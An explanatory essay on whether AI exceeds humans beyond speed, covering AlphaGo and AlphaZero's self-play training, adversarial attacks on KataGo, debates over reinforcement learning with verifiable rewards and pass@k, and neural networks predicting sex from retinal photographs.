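In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A position allows roughly 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170. Searching every possibility is therefore even less practical than in chess. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

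AlphaGo began as an imitator, much like Maia. DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the human's move. The network then improved through reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to pick promising moves and the second to judge the positions they led to. It also used a smaller, faster network to play quick trial games to the end. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

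AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would therefore almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo played it because its search and its estimates of who would win, which came from self-play, outweighed what it had learned about human habits. But people can sometimes find moves that they rarely play. In the fourth game Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, and went on to win.

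### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero's training

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. Its single network receives the current board and the last few positions. It outputs a probability *p* for every move and a value *v* between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the player to move is certain to win. The network's weights start out random, so its first outputs are meaningless.

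To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. In each simulation, it follows the moves with the highest sum *Q* + *U* until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. *Q* is a move's average evaluation so far. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network considers promising or that the search has neglected:

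*U* = *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*),

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. A favourite with a *P* of 0.4 that it has tried 60 times gets a bonus of about 0.07. An untried move with a *P* of 0.05 gets 0.5. The program will try the second move next unless the favourite's average evaluation is at least 0.43 higher. In this way the search can overrule the network's first impression.

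After the simulations, the program plays a move that they visited often. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program records the result *z* as 1 or −1 for each position, from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)^2 − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part penalises the network for misjudging who would win. The second part has the same form as the penalty for language models, but its target is π, the share of simulations that went to each move, instead of a human's choice.

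The network is still imitating, but it imitates a stronger player, which is itself when it runs 1,600 simulations before choosing a move. Once it has learned to make the improved moves without searching, a search that starts from them finds better moves again. A new version replaced the old one for generating games only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match. The results of the games provide a check on this process, because a network that copied a bad search would lose.

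The first version played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo program that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. Early on it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. It then rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were new to them. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only much later in training.

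People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a network design suited to a grid and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. But it got none of its playing ability from human games, so it isn't human-derived AI in the sense used here. The version that beat Lee was human-derived, and so was AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then used nearly the same training method as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals online 60 games to 0, so starting from human data didn't limit it to human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat it 89 games to 11. Learning from human games may have held AlphaGo Master back, but it also used hand-designed features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

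### Judgement and search

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. The tournament is a way to test whether programs that learn by playing themselves win only because they search faster.

| Player | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
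| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play came from combining its neural network with search. Search added 2,130 points to the program's rating. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network alone was probably weaker than the best humans, since Lee Sedol's rating on a comparable scale was around 3,500.

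But the network alone still has professional strength. Playing the move it rated highest, with no lookahead, it would score about 37 per cent against AlphaGo Fan, which had search and 176 graphics processors. The differences between the full programs are also hard to explain by speed. AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, though it used 4 of Google's AI chips and AlphaGo Lee used 48. A person could also work through 1,600 simulations in about four and a half hours, at ten seconds per position, but they would probably still lose because they would judge the positions less well.

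For the most direct comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, a server where amateurs play. It chose the same move as professionals in 54.3 per cent of test positions, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network after three days. Yet with search, the self-taught program beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games with smaller errors (0.177 against 0.207), although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. Both programs played on equally fast hardware, so the difference must come from what they had learned. Training on professionals' games might have narrowed the gap, but it would still have rewarded the network for agreeing with people rather than for winning.

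A defender of the speed-only thesis can reply that fast search produced the network's judgement. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the 40-day version ran roughly nine trillion simulations over its 29 million games. A person taking ten seconds per simulation would need about three million years. This is a fair point about how the program learned, and the time test doesn't settle it, because nobody can say what a person would discover in three million years. But people as a group have surely played far more than 29 million games, over many centuries, without finding everything AlphaGo Zero found. One difference is that a single network learned from all of its games, whereas human lessons are scattered among millions of players.

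Search during training may not be essential. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, a program trained by self-play without search. After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached a level Liu and Wang describe as comparable to AlphaGo's.

Chess gives similar evidence. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies one self-play method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In a match that year against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, though these figures exaggerate the difference in computation because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but AlphaZero also won a longer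 match in 2018 under fairer conditions. In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave it a small neural network too, and it then played better while examining fewer positions per second.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's judgement might rest on concepts that humans lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts inside the network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players, including current and former world champions.

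The network represents each position as long lists of numbers, one list per layer. The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a combination of a few of the network's numbers that was consistently higher along the chosen line, and treated each such combination as a candidate concept.

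Most candidate concepts were familiar, or useful in only one position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version find the right moves in new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could describe those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

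In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to develop it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved.

Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

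These are small numbers, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The first scores may be more informative, because some of the best players alive, with time to think, missed three quarters of the moves.

Each idea in the bishop example was familiar, but their combination surprised the grandmaster. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that human players rely on rules such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero is freer to ignore them. A fast copy of a grandmaster might keep relying on these rules for a long time. But the players made progress after only four examples per concept, so people can learn these concepts. The researchers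 selected for concepts that were easy to teach, so it is still unknown whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people cannot learn.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

The history of Go is a rough test of what humans would have achieved with more time. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. It used KataGo, a superhuman program that learns by self-play, to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017.

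The review *Computers and chess masters* describes related work in which players improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining most. It also reports a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players serving in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

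To check whether players had improved by memorising the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues looked only at human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, and found a similar improvement. Moves after move 20 also improved, and by that point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. New moves improved too. Before superhuman programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points below other moves on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1.

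KataGo is a slightly flawed measure of how well professionals play, since those who train with it may learn to reach positions that it rates highly. It is so much stronger than they are that its ratings are probably right on average, but some of the measured improvement could come from players matching KataGo's biases rather than playing better.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted players' choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' result, because players can start in familiar ways and still play better afterwards.

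The 66 years in which professional Go play barely improved are hard to explain if AI exceeds people only in speed. Hundreds of professionals worked full time on the game, kept records and studied one another's ideas, yet they improved less in that time than in the few years after they saw how the programs played. They might have found the same ideas within a few more centuries, but they seem to have been held back less by a lack of time than by having no reason to doubt what their teachers had taught them.

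### A trick that beats superhuman programs

In 2022 researchers found a serious weakness in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, then learned the winning method and used it without a computer's help to beat a range of superhuman programs convincingly. He won 14 of 15 games against one program.

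The attacker lets the program build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The program keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late. Most amateurs would notice the danger. Self-play probably didn't correct the mistake because neither side tended to build such rings, so the situation rarely came up in training.

More search doesn't reliably help. The attacking program could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero examined in training. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges the ring in nearly all of them, examining more positions repeats the error.

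KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding such positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made the attack harder but did not stop it. A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network, but new attackers beat those programs too.

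These defeats count against the idea that the programs are superhuman at everything in Go, and also against the idea that they are fast versions of human players. A professional who could think thousands of times faster would not repeatedly lose to an amateur in the same way. KataGo has a different kind of understanding of the game than a person does, better in most positions and worse in a few.

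### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from self-play in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, through sensors and software as well as conversation.

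Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards bears most directly on whether AI can exceed human intelligence in more than speed. If people score an action before anyone knows its consequences, they can reward only what already looks good to them, and they might give a low score to a strategy like AlphaGo's move 37. Silver and Sutton would instead use measured outcomes, such as exam results for a tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. They make a similar argument about reasoning. A model trained to think like people of a thousand years ago might explain physical events in religious terms. To discover Newton's laws, it would have to test its ideas against the world.

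An outcome that is easy to measure may not be what people want. A low resting heart rate, for example, can be a sign of fitness or of illness. Silver and Sutton suggest combining many measurements and letting users' feedback adjust the combination. This would bring back human judgement, but people would judge results instead of individual decisions, so the AI could still find methods they would never have thought of.

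Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build AI on this principle. Press reports in early 2026 said it was seeking about $1 billion in its first funding round. If the company succeeded without any human data, the speed-only thesis would not apply to the result, because the thesis concerns AI built from human intelligence. An agent that began as a language model and then learned from experience, which the essay also allows, would test the thesis directly.

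### How far other problems resemble games

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that move 37 was a sign that the techniques behind AlphaGo were ready for real scientific problems. But AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific success, did not learn by self-play. Go has several properties that make self-play work unusually well.

A computer can simulate Go perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the need for exact rules or a perfect model as a limitation of AlphaGo's methods. DeepMind's later program MuZero weakened this requirement. It works without predefined rules because it learns to predict the consequences of its moves, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But it still had to play a huge number of games, and software had to supply the results.

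AlphaGo Zero completed about 19 games a second during its first three days. If each game were instead a laboratory experiment that took a month, a company running a thousand at once would need about 400 years to complete as many. An accurate simulator could remove the delay, but the system would then also learn the simulator's errors.

Go is also a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so perfect play is safe against any opponent. When cooperation matters, good play depends on what other players expect. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances in Europe, researchers at Meta found that a program trained only by self-play did badly among players who behaved like humans, because it had learned conventions that they did not follow. Human data may therefore contain information about negotiation, teaching or management that no amount of self-play could replace.

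Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can often check the results. But they have no opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. In self-play each side wins about half the games, so even a beginner gets useful feedback. A system with random weights that tried to prove a hard theorem would fail every time and learn almost nothing. Training on human work first gives it a reasonable chance of solving some problems, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start.

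## Language models trained by trial and error on checkable problems

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers can train it further on mathematics and programming by rewarding correct answers, much as AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing itself. This training makes models much better at both subjects. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

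### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the model's code, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the model more likely to write the successful solutions, including the steps that led to the answer, and less likely to write the failed ones. The program usually doesn't check the steps, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

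A common method, GRPO, gives each solution the weight

(*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all the solutions to that problem. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, a model therefore gets no signal from the problems that lie furthest beyond it. Even a problem that it solves once in 100 tries gives a signal in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight.

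### One try and 256 tries

Researchers test whether a model can solve a problem at all by letting it try many times. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* tries. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its probability of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they collect *n* solutions, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

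pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* solutions picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. With ten solutions, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. They then average the results over all problems. This gives a steadier estimate than making only *k* tries.

Training can make a model much better at solving problems in one try but worse at solving them within 256 tries. For example, a base model with a 1 per cent chance per try on every problem would solve 1 per cent of the problems in one try and about 92 per cent within 256, because 1 − 0.99^256 is about 0.92. If training gave the model a 90 per cent chance per try on 70 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest, it would solve 63 per cent in one try but never more than 70 per cent, however many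 tries it had. The base model would overtake it at about 120 tries.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared them to versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The problems ranged from school exercises to the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. They also tested models on programming tasks and on mathematical problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved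 about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

The trained models also solved hardly any problems that the base models didn't. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model hadn't solved.

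Longer training widened the gap with the base model. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, the trained model's one-try score on its training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. On new problems of the same kind, the share it solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell from 68.3 to 63.9 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training sharpened abilities the base model already had and did not add new ways of reasoning.

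They attribute the contrast with Go to the number of choices. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so it can't start with random choices as AlphaGo Zero did and has to rely on what it learned from text. This keeps the search close to solutions the model is already likely to produce, because most departures from them are nonsense and earn no reward.

But the narrowing didn't always happen. When Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on new problems when given 256 tries at each, and three scored slightly lower. Their evidence that the training added little is stronger than their evidence that it always reduces what a model can solve.

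### Lucky guesses and short training runs

Some of the base models' successes at large *k* may be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On a set of school exercises, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass a set of tests.

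These checks address much of the objection, but they cover few problems. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that a group led by Xumeng Wen proposed counting an answer as a success only if the reasoning is also correct. Reinforcement learning looks better by that measure.

The training runs may also have been too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats a complaint by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia that researchers often stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find new ways of reasoning. But pass@256 was falling in the run that Yue and colleagues followed to step 450, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

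### Prolonged training

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried a different kind of long training run, called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). It penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and occasionally replaces that version with a newer one. This helps keep the model's solutions varied. The researchers claimed that ProRL expanded what a small model could solve, especially in areas where the starting model was weak. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites ProRL as evidence that reasoning can keep improving over thousands of training steps.

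Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then tested its models with up to 16,384 tries on some tasks. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On a hard version of graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, ProRL raised the one-try score from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 tries both models solved every puzzle. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised the one-try score from 4 to 28 per cent but lowered the score with 1,024 tries from 40 to 30 per cent.

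On three tasks, the first version of ProRL still led its starting model at the largest number of tries. One task involved colouring graphs with 20 points, and another involved applying a transformation to a row of digits. These tasks are the best evidence that training really expanded what the model could solve, although the starting model was still improving with more tries. Wu and colleagues also noticed that the starting model often gave answers in a form that the checking program didn't accept, whereas ProRL had learned the format by training on tasks from the same collection. They corrected for this in their own test, but some of the gains first reported for ProRL may have come from formatting.

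Long training runs can stop producing gains. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's second version stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and that continuing in the same way eventually made the model worse. It improved again when it made 512 tries at each problem instead of 16. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, it will succeed at least once in about 2 per cent of groups of 16 tries and 40 per cent of groups of 512, so it can learn from many more hard problems.

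*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) proposes that coverage shrinks partly because training continues on problems the model has already learned. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. It can only make the model favour fewer kinds of solution. In one experiment, later training hardly improved one-try scores on two problem sets but greatly reduced scores at large *k*. The paper also reports evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from rewarding a model too often for problems it has already learned.

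### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to provide a training signal where ordinary training has none. They let each of five models try every training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by difficulty. A separate teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve. Each model learned to imitate these solutions, then practised on a suitable range of problems with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the cycle three times.

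Before training, the five models failed in all 256 tries on a combined 538 test problems. Afterwards they could solve 226 of these, but the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so they must have lost the ability to solve about 38 others. This training raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

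This is the largest expansion in any of these studies, but the training combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raises a model's score however many tries it gets. In a similar comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model that imitated worked solutions covered at least as many problems as before on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced coverage on four. Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so how much each contributed is unknown.

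The five models' starting scores are also strangely low. DeepSeek reported that one of them scores 86 per cent on the 2024 AIME with one try, but in this study it scored zero, and only 17 per cent with 256 tries. A limit on answer length might explain this, since the model normally writes very long answers. If so, it could already solve some of the problems counted as "unsolved". For another model, the paper counts 86 unsolved problems at the start, but the model's test scores imply 53.

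### Long solutions from reliable steps

A model may become able to solve a long problem just by getting better at each step. If it gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it completes five steps 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5), but at 70 per cent per step this rises to 17 per cent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with invented systems of symbols, including one based on the turns of a Rubik's Cube. They trained models only on single operations, then gave them problems that required two to five operations. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 tries, 22.6 per cent became solvable in at least one try in eight, and the average success rate on these was about 60 per cent.

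Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, even though the training may add no new knowledge. But a model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success on each try would succeed about once in 400 tries, so a test that allowed 1,024 tries, as some of Yue and colleagues' tests did, would probably have shown that the base model had the ability too.

Training on single steps doesn't always teach a model to combine them. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised separate operations on data structures often got better at those operations without reliably getting better at tasks that combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a direct comparison in which practice on single steps raised accuracy on unseen four-step problems by 10 percentage points, while practice on three-step problems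 raised it by 37.8. Models apparently also have to learn how to pass the result of one step to the next. However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning builds combined skills only in a model that already has the separate ones, and otherwise only amplifies what is already there.

One experiment came closer to a new method. In Countdown puzzles, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 5 from 8, 4 and 3 by 8 ÷ 4 + 3. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a model trained without any puzzles that used this pattern or longer patterns built from it. The model learned to use the pattern anyway. The base model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with a great many tries. Abreu and colleagues, whose taxonomy separates combining known skills from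 discovering new ones, would presumably call this generalisation, since the model already knew how to divide and add.

### Whether fewer tries mean speed or ability

A base model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its tries needs about 230 tries for a 90 per cent chance of success. If a trained model has a 90 per cent chance in one try, and a program can pick out the right answer, the base model would do as well if it ran about 230 times faster. Under the time test, the difference between the two models on checkable problems is therefore one of speed.

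Extra tries help much less without a checker. Someone with 230 answers, of which two or three are right, still has to know which to trust, and taking the most common answer will usually give a wrong one. The trained model gives the right answer in a single try. It has gained something like judgement, which a faster copy of the base model would lack.

The number of tries needed soon becomes impractical as solutions get longer. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 200 steps about once in 1.4 billion tries. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If this counts as only a difference of speed, then even a program that picks tokens at random has every ability. Choosing from 50,000 tokens, it would write any given 300-token solution about once in 10^1,410 tries. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on practical numbers of tries. Whether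 a base model counts as already having an ability therefore depends partly on how many tries researchers allow.

AlphaGo's move 37 shows how much it matters whether a system can select a good move as well as produce it occasionally. The program estimated that a human would play the move once in 10,000 times. An imitator that chose its moves by those estimates would have a 63 per cent chance of playing it at least once in 10,000 tries, so by the standard of pass@10,000 it could probably find the move. But unlike AlphaGo, it would have had no basis for selecting that move over thousands of bad ones.

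### Whether a base model's rare successes are human

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model, the speed-only thesis would also require that humans can do whatever the base model does on its luckiest tries. In nearly all of these experiments they could, because people had written the problems and either knew the answers or could easily work them out. The studies compare trained models with base models, not with people. A small model that learns to solve contest problems for teenagers hasn't exceeded human intelligence, even if its base model couldn't solve them.

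The claim could be false for harder problems. A base model learns from people in every field, so it gives some probability to combinations of techniques that no single person knows. Most of these combinations would be useless, but a few might solve problems that nobody has solved. If a program could recognise those successes, training could make them common, and so produce an ability that no human had by sharpening what was already in the base model. None of these studies looked for such a case.

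The base models' abilities may not all come from people, either. ProRL started from a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that was itself trained with verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5's developers included text written by other models in its training data. Some of the rare successes could therefore come from the earlier training of other models.

A better test would use problems that a program can check but no person has solved. Researchers could run a base model trained only on human writing on these problems many thousands of times, then train it with verifiable rewards on other problems and run it again. If the base model solved one, that would show its range already went beyond what people had managed. If only the trained model did, sharpening would be a less likely explanation. Models trained with such rewards have since solved open mathematical problems, but without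 a comparison to matching base models, it is unclear whether the base models could have solved them too.

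## Models that read medical images and biological sequences

LeCun's argument needs an example of a structured task that a machine can learn but people can't do, and medical images may provide one. Doctors could not see the back of a living eye until the ophthalmoscope came into use in the mid-1800s, so natural selection can't have favoured people who were good at interpreting images of it. In 2017 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible.

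Maia and the models behind chatbots learned from what people did, whereas this network learned from facts in patients' records. Its training included no one's opinion of the photographs, so it was never trained to match a human expert.

### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 of the patients were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest had visited clinics that use EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. Each network had 22 million weights and learned to predict facts in a patient's record from the photograph. The researchers averaged the predictions of ten networks and tested the averaged predictions on 13,025 other patients.

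They measured accuracy by the AUC, the "area under the curve" of a graph that plots correct detections against false alarms. For sex, the AUC equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both UK Biobank and EyePACS. The networks were much less accurate at identifying smokers, with an AUC of 0.71. They also estimated age in UK Biobank with an average error of about 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age every time.

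Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result, but replications soon followed. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported an AUC of 0.93 for a model that doctors had trained with automated software, without writing any code. Their photographs also came from UK Biobank, so they tested the model on 252 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London as well. It correctly identified the sex of 85.4 per cent of those with a healthy fovea, the centre of the retina, but only 69.4 per cent of those with disease there. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained a model on a mixed group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80. The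 finding has therefore been replicated, but the AUC of 0.97 is the best result rather than a typical one.

### Teaching people to see the difference

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such a network detects and then teach people to detect it too. They trained their own network on a few thousand photographs. With so little data, it reached an AUC of only 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public collection.

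One program then highlighted the areas that most affected the network's output. Another altered photographs until the network classified them as more strongly male or female, and the "male" versions tended to gain thick tubes that looked like blood vessels. The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about differences between male and female eyes. Nine held in 100 new photographs, and five of those held again in another 400. On average, the male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, with more branches and more nodes (the points where vessels meet or end). Vessels also covered more of the upper retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

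The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one male and one female eye, and chose the male eye. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent, both consistent with guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, which explained the new features and included 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. On a second set of 100 pairs, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent.

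These scores can be compared with the networks' because the AUC is also the chance of choosing correctly from a random pair. After a quarter of an hour, people did about as well as the small network whose features they had learned, but scored far below the 97 per cent expected of Poplin and colleagues' networks. The comparison is approximate because the photographs were different.

The five features can't account for a score of 97 per cent, so the larger networks must be using much more information. Male eyes in the last set of photographs had 349 nodes on average and female eyes 333, with a standard deviation of about 56. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who counted the nodes exactly and always picked the eye with more as the male one in a male and female pair would be right about 58 per cent of the time. Even if all five features varied independently, which the three measurements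 of the vessel network surely don't, perfect use of them would give only about 65 per cent. According to Korot and colleagues, a group led by Yamashita statistically combined measurements of features that researchers had chosen, such as the angles of blood vessels, and reached an AUC of 0.78 on a very small set of photographs.

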